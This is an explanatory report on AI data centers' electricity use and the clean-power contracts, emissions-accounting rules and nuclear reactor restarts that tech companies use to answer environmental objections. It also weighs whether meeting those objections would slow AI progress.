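# Clean-power deals and efficiency gains that answer environmental objections without slowing AI

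## Why a cleaner data center is not a slower AI industry

AI companies train and run their systems in data centers, which are buildings full of computers. Environmental groups and people who live nearby have objected to the electricity and water these buildings use. In response, the companies sign long-term contracts for nuclear and renewable power, pledge to pay for projects that save or restore water elsewhere, and point to chips that do more calculation with each unit of electricity. These measures concern how much harm a data center does, which is a separate question from how fast AI systems improve, though campaigners and legislators have sometimes confused the two.

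### Power, energy, compute and capability

AI data centers handle both training and inference. In training, a model learns patterns from large amounts of text and other data. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent training run for a leading model took around 10^26 calculations and that a chatbot reply takes around 10^14. Hundreds of thousands of specialized chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs), packed into refrigerator-sized racks, share the work of a training run. One standard Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. The electricity becomes heat, which liquid coolant carries from the chips to a loop of water.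 The site then releases the heat outdoors by evaporating water in a cooling tower or by blowing air over refrigerator coils. The second method uses much less water.

Reports on data centers use both megawatts and megawatt-hours, which are easy to confuse. Megawatts measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. Megawatt-hours measure energy, the amount it draws over a period. A site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour. Seattle uses around 9 million megawatt-hours a year, and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much power.

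Carbon emissions and most clean-power purchases are counted by the megawatt-hour. But before a company can switch on more chips, it needs megawatts at that site, around the clock. It can therefore buy as many clean megawatt-hours in a year as it uses while a gas plant supplies the building. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft plans a similar arrangement for its Mount Pleasant data center in Wisconsin, where the primary power comes from natural gas and the company will build a 250-megawatt solar project elsewhere to offset it.

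Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run AI systems. Capability is what the systems can do, such as write a working program or prove a theorem. Capability has risen with compute so consistently that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* calls AI progress "dominated by scale". The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has grown more slowly, roughly doubling each year, partly because of better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. Better software also lets developers reach a given level of performance with less compute.

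### What environmental critics object to

Data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours), and the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 950 in 2030, according to its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The 2025 figure was around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. AI-focused sites used about a third of it, or 155 terawatt-hours, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The share is higher and rising faster in the United States, where data centers use 4 to 5 percent of electricity now and may use 9 to 17 percent by 2030, according to scenarios in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry.

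Critics object to the side effects of that growth. In Food & Water Watch's letter to Congress, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), more than 200 groups blamed data centers for fossil-fuel pollution, strained water supplies and rising electricity bills. On emissions, critics can cite the companies' own reports. Webber (2026), in *Big tech was embracing clean energy and turning a corner*, found that over roughly the first five years of their climate commitments, emissions rose by nearly 50 percent at Google, 33 percent at Amazon, more than 23 percent at Microsoft and more than 60 percent at Meta. Some burdens are local, as in Memphis, where levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked near a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI after the company installed gas turbines there. LSE's *What direct risks does AI pose to the climate and environment?* lists the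 mining of minerals for hardware as a concern alongside energy and water. Still, data centers of all kinds produce less than 1 percent of global carbon dioxide emissions, and analysts disagree about how much they have raised electricity bills.

### Two aims

A person who objects to the AI buildout may want less environmental harm, which means fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide, less water drawn from a dry basin, cleaner air beside the turbines. Or the person may want slower growth of capability, out of fear of what more powerful systems will do or what people will do with them. Many want both. Two lines of simplified bookkeeping show why getting one need not bring the other:

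compute = energy used × calculations per unit of energy

emissions = energy used × emissions per unit of energy

Replacing a gas plant with a nuclear one lowers emissions per unit of energy without reducing compute, so the training run goes ahead as before. A more efficient chip does more calculations per unit of energy, so a company can do the same computing with less energy and lower emissions, or more computing with the same energy and emissions. Of these factors, only energy use affects both compute and emissions, so cutting it on its own lowers both. But Our World in Data concludes that, for people worried about climate, how companies generate the electricity arguably matters more than how much of it AI uses.

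A law that stopped the largest AI training runs would probably leave most of the industry's emissions in place. Training Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025, took about 0.31 terawatt-hours, or 0.2 percent of the electricity AI data centers used that year. Developing a model takes a good deal more electricity than its final training run, because companies spend many times more compute on experiments and abandoned models. Even so, inference probably accounts for most of AI's electricity use.

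Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but also disputes many popular claims about data centers, similarly distinguishes slowing AI progress from reducing AI use. He argues that restrictions on new data centers mostly make AI slower and more expensive for the public, while the training that worries him continues at perhaps a dozen large campuses. He may understate the connection between the two, since companies fund training partly by selling inference.

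Members of Congress have pursued the goals of reducing environmental harm and slowing AI together. The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a bill, with a Senate companion from Bernie Sanders, that would ban building or expanding data centers until Congress passes legislation on the economic, environmental and safety impacts of AI. A halt to construction would serve both goals while it lasted, whereas a clean-power contract serves only the environmental one.

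### A proposed alliance with the climate movement

In 2024, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write, proposed in a short, openly exploratory post that the campaign to slow AI ally itself with the climate movement. The proposal started from a forecast that AI would need about 5 percent of US electricity by 2026, 20 percent by 2028 and the equivalent of all of it by 2030. The contributor reasoned that clean sources could not grow that fast, so AI companies would have to burn large quantities of fossil fuels or do without the power. Climate advocates would oppose the fuel and AI-slowdown advocates would oppose the AI, so both would press for limits on large training runs. The climate movement had a large public following, experience in getting polluting industries regulated, and corporate climate pledges it could use to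 embarrass the companies, while the slowdown campaign had very little of this.

The forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the contributor misread it. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, gave those percentages for all AI investment worldwide, measured against US electricity production. The forum post presented them as the needs of the next training runs, which are much smaller. AI-focused data centers around the world used the equivalent of 3.6 percent of US production in 2025, while a single one-gigawatt site, roughly the largest in operation, draws about 0.2 percent. Another year of growth at the 50 percent the IEA recorded would bring the worldwide share to about 5.5 percent, so Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 looks close. His figure for 2030 looks much too high, because the IEA projects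 that AI-focused sites will use the equivalent of about 11 percent of current US production that year, though some analysts think the agency is too conservative.

Aschenbrenner wanted the data centers built quickly in the United States, and he thought natural gas could power them. He saw "rigid climate commitments", including the green pledges of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as an obstacle. He wanted AI built faster, but he and a campaigner who wanted it slowed both expected that holding AI companies to clean power would slow them down.

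The contributor conceded that the alliance could go wrong if climate advocates pressed for a rapid expansion of green energy, which would do nothing to slow AI. The contributor thought this was manageable, arguing that people in the wider sustainability movement would find a doubling of energy consumption abhorrent whatever the source. If that guess is wrong and climate groups would accept AI that runs on clean power, the companies can end the alliance by buying clean power.

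One commenter who supported the idea argued that limiting emissions indirectly limits AI, because AI capability depends on compute, compute requires energy, and energy use generally raises emissions. The same commenter expected this to hold only until new energy technology weakened the link between energy use and emissions, or better algorithms reduced the need for compute. Another warned that the industry might become efficient or clean enough to make climate advocates more optimistic about AI, and that the advocates might in any case come to feel used.

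The most critical commenter made three objections to tying AI risk to climate. It would make AI risk a partisan issue, because the climate movement is so closely aligned with the Democrats. Governments regularly let national security override climate policy and would do so again if AI looked valuable enough. And defenders of AI could reply that faster technical progress would make decarbonization so much easier that even a decade of doubled US emissions would be worth it on climate grounds alone. The commenter therefore called the environmental case an "easy-to-disarm argument". But that reply relies on future benefits, which skeptics can doubt. A signed contract with a nuclear plant answers the environmental case more immediately and doesn't depend on any view about the future of AI.

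Matthew McRedmond defended the proposal in the replies. He granted that the emissions would be justified if large training runs turned out well. But he wrote that most policymakers do not expect AI to transform the world, and that a climate argument could win their support for limits without first convincing them that it will. The climate argument is more likely to work if security concerns override climate concerns less often than they override warnings about AI safety, but he did not claim to know whether they do.

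### The argument in four premises

The opposing view, that environmental objections can be met in full while AI goes on as before, rests on four premises:

1. The objections concern side effects of computing, such as emissions and water use.
2. Companies can remove those side effects.
3. Removing them satisfies the people who objected.
4. Removing them does not slow AI.

If all four hold, a company can meet every environmental demand, lose its environmental opponents and still train larger models on schedule. Each could fail independently.

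The objections might concern AI itself. The signers of the 2025 letter to Congress listed job losses alongside water and carbon, citing an AI executive's warning that the technology could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Power contracts do not address job losses. But from the polling, Masley thinks most opponents of data centers are moved by claims about the buildings' environmental and economic effects, and very few volunteer anything like a worry about AI safety.

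The companies might be unable to remove the environmental side effects, or might remove them only in their emissions accounting. A clean-power contract has no physical effect if the solar farm would have been built anyway, and growth in the number of sites can outweigh real improvements at each one. Webber reports that tech companies bought record amounts of clean energy in 2024 and 2025, while their emissions were much higher than when they made their climate commitments.

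Opponents might stay opposed after the harm is gone because they distrust the company, dislike the building, or think the industry should not exist. More than 520 organizations signed a second letter to Congress in June 2026. Food & Water Watch announced the letter in *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Its organizing director, Emily Wurth, said there that the question was "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly, and a cleaner data center would do little to satisfy someone who thinks it can't.

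Cleaning up data centers could slow AI or speed it up. Clean power might cost more than gas or arrive later, and environmental demands would then slow AI, as both Aschenbrenner and the forum contributor assumed. Or meeting those demands might speed AI up, because a more efficient data center can do more computing with the same megawatts, and a company with fewer opponents may get its permits sooner. People disagree about how much the permits matter. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centers in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked sites elsewhere. If that is anywhere near right, local opposition barely delays the industry, and winning over opponents would save it little time.

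## Renewable purchase contracts and what they change on the grid

Technology companies base most of their clean-electricity claims on power purchase agreements, or PPAs. A PPA is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output, or the financial equivalent, at an agreed price. It can lead to a new solar farm being built, or it can cover one that a developer would have built anyway. Under current accounting rules, the company's emissions report may look the same in both cases.

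### How a PPA works

Technology companies usually sign renewable purchase contracts before the plant exists. By then, a developer has leased land, applied for a grid connection and worked out what a solar farm would cost. But banks are reluctant to lend against wholesale electricity prices, which change by the hour and which nobody can forecast fifteen years ahead. Under the contract, the technology company agrees to pay a fixed price for every megawatt-hour the farm generates, often for 10 to 20 years. The developer uses the contract to get a loan and builds the farm. The company starts paying when the farm starts generating.

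In a physical PPA, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity at an agreed point on the grid. A utility or other supplier usually delivers it and makes up the shortfall when the farm produces too little. Unless the farm has a private line to the data center, its electricity goes into the grid, and the data center draws from the same mix as its neighbors.

A financial PPA, also known as a virtual PPA, involves no delivery at all. The developer sells the farm's electricity on the local wholesale market, and the two parties then settle the difference between the market price and the agreed one. With a fixed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the settlement works like this:

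| Market price | Developer earns from the market | Settlement | Developer ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | Buyer pays developer $20 | $50 |
| $70 | $70 | Developer pays buyer $20 | $50 |

In a month when the farm generates 10,000 megawatt-hours, one side pays the other $200,000, and the developer ends up with $500,000 either way. The buyer still has to buy electricity for its data center separately. If it pays the same market price for that electricity, the PPA fixes its own cost at $50 per megawatt-hour too. If it pays a fixed tariff, or its data center is on a grid where prices move differently, the PPA is closer to a bet that power prices will rise. The contract doesn't change the data center's physical supply, and the farm can be a thousand miles away.

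The buyer's claim to clean power comes from energy certificates. For each megawatt-hour the farm generates, a registry issues one certificate, a tradable record that the generation came from a specific clean source. Both kinds of PPA normally pass the certificates to the buyer, so in the example the company receives 10,000 of them whether the market price was $30 or $70. It then retires them, which prevents anyone else from claiming the same megawatt-hours. If the developer kept the certificates and sold them to another firm, the company would have a hedge against electricity prices but no claim to clean power. A company can also buy certificates alone, usually for a small fraction of what the electricity costs.

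Todd Jones of the Center for Resource Solutions, a nonprofit that certifies renewable energy sales, argues that certificates prevent double counting and pool demand, and that any stricter system would still need them. He is probably right about that, but a registry can establish only who may claim a megawatt-hour. The certificate's owner may have done nothing to cause the generation.

### Additionality

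Additionality is whether clean power exists because of the buyer's contract and would not have existed without it. Consider three purchases.

A developer needs $50 per megawatt-hour to repay the loans on a solar farm, but the market price in the region averages $40, so no bank will lend. A technology company then signs a power purchase agreement (PPA) at $50, and the developer builds the farm. All or most of the output is additional, depending on whether the lower midday prices caused by the extra solar power discourage the next developer.

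A second developer can build for $35 in the same region. The farm is profitable at market prices, and other customers would sign if the technology company didn't. The PPA gives the developer a steadier income and the company its certificates, but the grid ends up with the same power plants it would have had without the PPA.

The third purchase is a batch of certificates from a hydroelectric dam whose owner repaid the construction loans decades ago. Unless the dam was about to close for lack of money, it would have generated the same electricity without the purchase.

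Each purchase produces one certificate per megawatt-hour, and the company can count all of them as zero-emission electricity in its accounts, but the purchases have very different effects on the grid. A data center adds demand, so if the company's purchase adds no new supply, other plants have to generate more. The Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, a joint statement signed by more than 100 civil society organizations, objects that a data center shifts emissions onto other sectors when it takes renewable power they need. The statement calls for renewable supply that is local and additional to what already exists or is planned.

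Nobody can observe what would have happened without a contract, so outsiders must infer additionality from circumstances. Two recent developments have opposite implications for it. In Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, John Powers, a former renewables executive at Schneider Electric, said that fewer businesses had signed wind and solar PPAs in 2026, partly because demand from data center companies was pushing prices up. When a technology company outbids a retailer for a solar farm, the purchase doesn't add a new farm, although higher prices should attract more developers in time. But Webber reported that federal tax credits for wind and solar would end in July 2026. Fewer farms can pay for themselves without the credits, so a PPA signed now may be more likely to determine whether a farm gets built than one signed in 2022.

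### A day of solar power for a constant load

Even a wind or solar farm that would not have been built without the contract generates power only at certain hours. Annual matching means buying as many clean megawatt-hours over a year as the buyer uses, regardless of when they are generated. Hourly matching means buying clean power generated on the same grid and in the same hours as the buyer uses electricity.

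For example, a data center that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner might have a PPA with a solar farm that generates the same amount each day. In a simplified pattern, the farm produces 100 megawatts in the early morning and late afternoon, 300 megawatts in the middle of the day, and nothing at night.

| Hours | Data center uses (MWh) | Solar farm generates (MWh) | Matched by the hour (MWh) | Surplus solar (MWh) | Drawn from other plants (MWh) |
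|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m.–9 a.m. and 3 p.m.–6 p.m. | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 a.m.–3 p.m. | 600 | 1,800 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 6 p.m.–6 a.m. | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Whole day | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

If every day looked like this one, the company could report 100 percent clean electricity under annual matching and 50 percent under hourly matching. The example is realistic. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), which sets out Google's own accounting method, states that companies that match all their annual use with wind or solar may still rely on carbon-emitting grid power for over half their demand. Google, which aims for hourly matching everywhere it operates, reported an hourly score of 66 percent for 2024, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026).

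Doubling the solar farm would raise the annual figure to 200 percent but leave the hourly figure at 50 percent. To raise the hourly figure, the company therefore has to pay for power that is available at night, such as wind, geothermal or nuclear, or for batteries that can store the 1,200 surplus megawatt-hours.

The mismatch's effect on the climate depends on what the surplus solar power displaces. Suppose gas plants supply the data center at night and emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or 480 tonnes a day. If the midday surplus lets gas plants elsewhere on the grid cut their output by the same 1,200 megawatt-hours, it avoids 480 tonnes and net emissions are zero. On a grid that already has a lot of solar power, three-quarters of the surplus might only displace output from other solar farms. The rest would avoid 120 tonnes, leaving a net increase of 360. On a grid where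 the surplus displaces coal, at perhaps 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would avoid 1,080 tonnes, more than twice the emissions from powering the data center at night.

These results all assume that the farm was built because of the contract. If the developer would have built it anyway, and gas plants meet the data center's demand around the clock, the data center adds 960 tonnes a day while its owner reports 100 percent clean power.

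### Location-based and market-based accounting

Nearly every large company calculates its emissions by the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard-setting body run jointly by two nonprofits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The rules sort emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the fuel a company burns itself, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, including those from making its chips and buildings.

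GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines the two figures that companies report for Scope 2. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grids where the company operates. The market-based figure uses the company's electricity contracts and certificates. A data center with a constant 100-megawatt load uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. On a grid that averages 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its location-based emissions are 350,400 tonnes. If its owner retires 876,000 certificates, its market-based emissions are zero.

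Neither figure measures how the company's decisions changed total emissions. The location-based figure barely changes if the company pays for a large solar farm that would not otherwise exist, and the market-based figure falls to zero even if every certificate came from the old dam.

The Protocol's board proposed a stricter market-based method and consulted on it from October 2025 to January 2026. Large organizations would have to match their consumption hour by hour with clean power from places that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller organizations could still match annually, and a legacy clause would protect some existing contracts. For unmatched consumption, companies would apply the emissions rate of the power nobody else had claimed or, if that rate was unavailable, a fossil-fuel rate. The solar-supplied data center's reported emissions would rise from zero to 175,200 tonnes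 a year, assuming a rate of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour for its unmatched half.

Of the 909 respondents who answered the question about the hourly requirement, 70 percent gave it little or no support and 22 percent were in favor, Argus Media reports. Support among businesses was only 12 percent, according to Trellis. Nonprofits and academics split about evenly. Companies, industry groups and consultants supplied 62 percent of all responses, so the results mostly reflect the views of organizations that would have to comply or that advise those that would.

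At its July 2026 meeting, the board neither adopted nor abandoned the proposal. Members discussed having two market-based metrics, according to the minutes in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). One would reward purchases that are hourly, local and new. The other would keep annual matching, with loose geographic limits or none. Companies could make different claims under each. In an informal poll, a supermajority supported developing the idea, but the board left open whether companies would have to report both figures, one or neither. The Protocol is merging its wider corporate standard with the International Organization for Standardization's. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reports that a draft is due in the second quarter of 2027 and that the standard should take effect in 2028. In October, *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate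 Fight* (Worland, 2026) still described how to assign responsibility for each tonne as an open question.

Some companies may have to publish hourly figures before then. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate goals, has made hourly matching optional for now in its new standard, but *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation by the hour. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google is already expanding its use of certificates that record the hour of generation.

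### What each rule does to emissions

Supporters of hourly matching argue that it would make clean-power claims more accurate, because a company that claims to run on solar power at midnight is describing something that didn't happen. They also argue that the rule would direct money toward the batteries and round-the-clock plants that a cleaner grid will need. Opponents can accept the point about accuracy and still resist the rule if they think it would drive buyers away and so reduce the amount of clean power built.

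Most modeling supports the hourly rule over annual matching. A Princeton team simulated how the US grid would develop under different purchasing strategies and published the results in the journal *Joule* in January 2024. According to Princeton Engineering's summary, annual matching did almost nothing to reduce long-term emissions, and hourly matching was the only strategy studied that consistently lowered them. This is likely because a company matching annually buys the cheapest wind and solar power it can find, which comes from farms that developers would build without its help.

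Research on hydrogen supports this. Like a data center, an electrolyzer, which makes hydrogen by splitting water, is a large new load whose owner wants to call it clean. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes several such studies. Ricks and colleagues found in 2023 that annually matched hydrogen consistently caused more emissions than ordinary hydrogen made from natural gas, while hourly matching could bring emissions close to zero where competition for renewable sites was low. Zeyen and colleagues found in 2024 that annual or monthly matching could also avoid large increases in emissions, depending on the grid's mix of power plants and how flexibly the electrolyzer ran. That result may not carry over to AI, because owners of expensive chips have little reason to leave them idle every night.

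Hourly matching does not guarantee a reduction either. EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* finds that it can cut emissions, but the effect depends on government incentives, regional conditions and the available technologies. A company could also match every hour by buying the output of an existing dam or reactor on the same grid, which adds no clean power. Some respondents to the consultation therefore wanted claims limited to newer projects. The Protocol's proposal did not include a general limit of this kind, though it did restrict claims on some power that customers already fund through their utility bills.

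The opposing theory, which the Protocol's staff labeled "Market Expansion", is that easy rules bring in more buyers, whose money speeds up construction worldwide. Jones argues similarly that the transition needs far more demand, since only about 42 percent of US electricity comes from non-emitting sources. The theory works only if extra demand for certificates leads to extra power plants, and the Princeton results suggest that it mostly doesn't under annual matching in the United States.

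### Crediting avoided emissions

A rival group would drop matching as the goal and credit companies for the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever that happens, an approach advocates call emissionality, or consequential accounting. A megawatt-hour of new solar power avoids more emissions on a coal-heavy grid than on one with a midday surplus, so a company in California might avoid more by paying for a solar farm in India than for one nearby. The current rules discourage such purchases. In 2023 the software company Salesforce agreed to buy power from small clean-energy projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but the purchases did not reduce its reported Scope 2 emissions.

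Gavin McCormick runs WattTime, a nonprofit that estimates how a grid's emissions respond to changes in supply and demand. He told Trellis that the Protocol was choosing between a strict rule and a weak one while overlooking "cheap but more impactful options". He and his allies object that hourly matching would give companies a more precise inventory but less effect per dollar, an objection reflected in the title of WattTime's *Experts warn GHG Protocol's Scope 2 accounting proposal focuses on accuracy*.

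For carbon dioxide alone, this seems right in principle, because a tonne avoided in India helps the climate as much as a tonne avoided in California. But avoided emissions are hard to measure. An auditor can check whether a solar farm and a data center were running in the same hour, but to credit avoided emissions, the auditor has to estimate whether the farm would have existed anyway and which plants ran less because of it. The buyer has an interest in generous estimates of both. The Green Screen Coalition calls emissionality a false solution and accuses Amazon and Meta of promoting it so that they can keep burning fossil fuels while claiming renewable power. Solar panels abroad also do nothing for people who breathe the exhaust of a gas plant beside a data center.

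The Protocol has not settled this question either. According to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026), the board decided in July 2025 not to consult on a proposal for routine reporting of such effects. It moved the work to a different group, which could develop a method for all industries, not just electricity. Trellis reports that the Scope 2 group will now reconsider the approach.

### Record purchases and rising emissions

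Emissions at the four largest buyers of clean power have risen despite record purchases. Webber reported increases ranging from more than 23 percent at Microsoft to more than 60 percent at Meta. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) gives exact periods for two of the companies: emissions rose 54 percent at Google between 2019 and 2024, slightly above Webber's figure, and 23.4 percent at Microsoft between 2020 and 2024.

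Part of the explanation is that a PPA can reduce only the emissions a company reports for its electricity. The totals also include Scope 3 emissions, such as those from making the concrete, steel and silicon that a company buys in large amounts when it builds data centers quickly. In a passage quoted by Rottenberg and colleagues, Google acknowledged that cutting emissions may be hard because of both the energy that AI computing needs and the emissions from its growing investment in infrastructure. A company that already matches all its annual electricity use with renewable purchases cannot reduce the emissions from making its chips by signing more solar contracts.

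Companies' reported emissions from electricity probably understate their physical emissions. Their headline totals generally use market-based figures, which subtract clean-power contracts and certificates, including any that added nothing to the grid. Natural gas supplied more than 40 percent of the electricity that US data centers used in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency figures in Webber's report. A study by the research firm Rhodium Group attributed a 2.4 percent rise in US fossil-fuel emissions in 2025 partly to AI.

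Emissions might have risen further without the contracts, so none of this proves that they failed. But the volume of clean power a company buys is a poor guide to its emissions. A company can meet a carbon-neutral goal while its emissions grow. Jay Dietrich, who studies AI sustainability at the Uptime Institute, told Webber that he expects many data center operators to postpone their targets, but that the largest companies should be able to afford enough renewable energy and offsets to reach theirs.

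### New gas plants in Wisconsin and Louisiana

Microsoft is offsetting its Wisconsin data center with a solar project, but the center will draw some of its power from two new gas plants. In rural Louisiana, three gas plants will supply a very large Meta data center, while Meta invests in solar power elsewhere. Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Webber that such plants exist "only because of these data centers". If she is right, the gas plants meet the additionality test more clearly than many solar farms do.

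Microsoft's 250-megawatt solar project in Wisconsin is large for a solar farm. But solar panels in the upper Midwest average perhaps a fifth of their maximum output over a year, so the project would supply about 50 megawatts on average, or 438,000 megawatt-hours annually. A data center drawing a constant 500 megawatts would need ten such projects to match its annual use. Even then, the data center would need other power every night and for much of the winter.

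These arrangements look better or worse depending on the accounting method. Under annual matching, either company could report zero emissions from electricity if it bought enough solar power. The proposed hourly rule would count solar power only in daylight, so the company would have to report emissions from the gas burned at night. Under avoided-emissions accounting, the result would depend on what the solar farms displace. In Wisconsin, which still burns coal, a new farm might offset a good share of the gas plants' carbon dioxide.

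Local air pollution for residents near the gas plants is the same under every method. Google is trying something different in Decatur, Illinois, where it plans to buy electricity from a new gas plant that would capture its carbon dioxide and store it underground. If the equipment works, it would reduce carbon emissions at the plant itself whenever the plant runs.

The gas plants in Wisconsin and Louisiana could still be operating long after the solar contracts signed to offset them have expired. Webber reports that owners need about 30 years to recover the cost of a gas plant, while PPAs commonly run for 10 to 20 years. Some new gas plants do, however, replace dirtier coal plants.

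## Nuclear restarts, life extensions and uprates

Nuclear reactors run at nearly constant output and emit no carbon dioxide while running, so they can cover the night hours that solar contracts miss. Technology companies have signed four kinds of nuclear deal, which differ in how much electricity they add and how soon.

A restart reopens a closed reactor and adds its full output within a few years, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. A life extension keeps a reactor running past its planned closing date. It adds nothing to today's supply, but it prevents a later loss if the owner would otherwise have closed the plant. An uprate raises the output of an operating reactor, usually by a small fraction. New small reactors would add new supply, but none operates commercially in the United States, and developers mostly promise them for the 2030s.

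### The restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1

Three Mile Island, in the Susquehanna River about 10 miles south of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two reactors. Unit 2 partially melted down in 1979 and never ran again. The accident did not damage Unit 1, which closed in September 2019 because it was unprofitable. Unit 1 ran at 96.3 percent of its maximum output in its last year, according to its owner, Constellation (2024). Nuclear News' *Crane restart boosted by $1B LPO loan* (2025) places the closure in a wave of similar ones at plants with a single working reactor, including Oyster Creek in 2018 and Duane Arnold in 2020.

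In September 2024, Constellation announced that it would reopen Unit 1 as the Crane Clean Energy Center and that Microsoft would buy its power for 20 years. The reactor will send about 835 megawatts to the regional grid, and Microsoft will count the power against what its data centers in the region use. Constellation has to restore the turbine, generator, main transformer and cooling and control systems, which will cost about $1.6 billion. The federal government lent it $1 billion in November 2025. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the restart would help the country "win the AI race", which gives people who want AI slowed a reason to oppose it.

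Constellation also needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An owner that closes a reactor must certify that it has shut down for good and removed the fuel. Moore explains in *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* that once the regulator files those certifications, the license no longer authorizes operation. Constellation has therefore asked for an exemption and three license amendments. The amendments would revise the plant's technical rules, emergency plan and security plan, according to Nuclear News' *NRC posts hearing notice for Crane license amendments* (2026).

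Connecting Crane to the grid looked likely to take longer than repairing it. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, agreed to reconnect Crane from 2027 but found that the upgrades needed to deliver its full output could take until after 2030. Constellation proposed using the grid rights of two old units at Eddystone, a fossil-fuel plant near Philadelphia. The company had planned to close the units in 2025, but the Energy Department ordered it to keep them open. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of those rights to Crane in June 2026. The Eddystone units can still run, but they can no longer take part in the market that pays plants for being available when needed.

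The NRC finished its environmental review of the Crane restart in September and found no significant impact. The license requests were still pending, but Constellation said the project was ahead of schedule for a 2027 restart, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Approval would let the plant run only until its old license expires in April 2034, about seven years into Microsoft's 20-year contract. Constellation plans to apply separately to run it until 2054.

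If Crane runs as well as it did in its last year, its annual output will be:

835 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.963 ≈ 7.0 million megawatt-hours

OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene would use about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year if it drew a constant gigawatt. The entire output of the restarted Crane nuclear plant would cover about 80 percent of that. If Crane's output replaced electricity from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would avoid about 2.8 million tonnes a year.

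### Duane Arnold and Palisades

Google has a similar contract in Iowa, where it will buy most of the output of the Duane Arnold plant for 25 years, according to Stan (2026), in *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google*. The plant's owner, NextEra Energy, expects it to restart around the end of 2028 or early 2029 with 615 megawatts, 14 more than before. The government has lent NextEra up to $1.9 billion, but the restart still needs NRC approval, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026).

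James Danly, a deputy energy secretary, said the Duane Arnold plant would "drive down electricity costs". Stan points out that the government has not explained how, given that Google is buying most of the power. When the plant closed, its customers expected to save $300 million by replacing it with cheaper sources, including wind. The restart could still hold prices down if Google would have built its data centers anyway, because without the plant they would compete with households for a smaller supply.

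Palisades, an 805-megawatt plant in Michigan, is the furthest along. Its previous owner closed it in 2022 and transferred it to Holtec International for dismantling, but Holtec soon decided to reopen it. Workers began loading fuel in August 2026 but stopped in September when one fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, tilted after being placed in the reactor. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it. By November 30, Palisades had all 204 assemblies in place and was in cold shutdown, with its coolant below 200 degrees Fahrenheit, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

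No commercial reactor anywhere is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). The three American restart attempts would restore about 2.25 gigawatts, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans.

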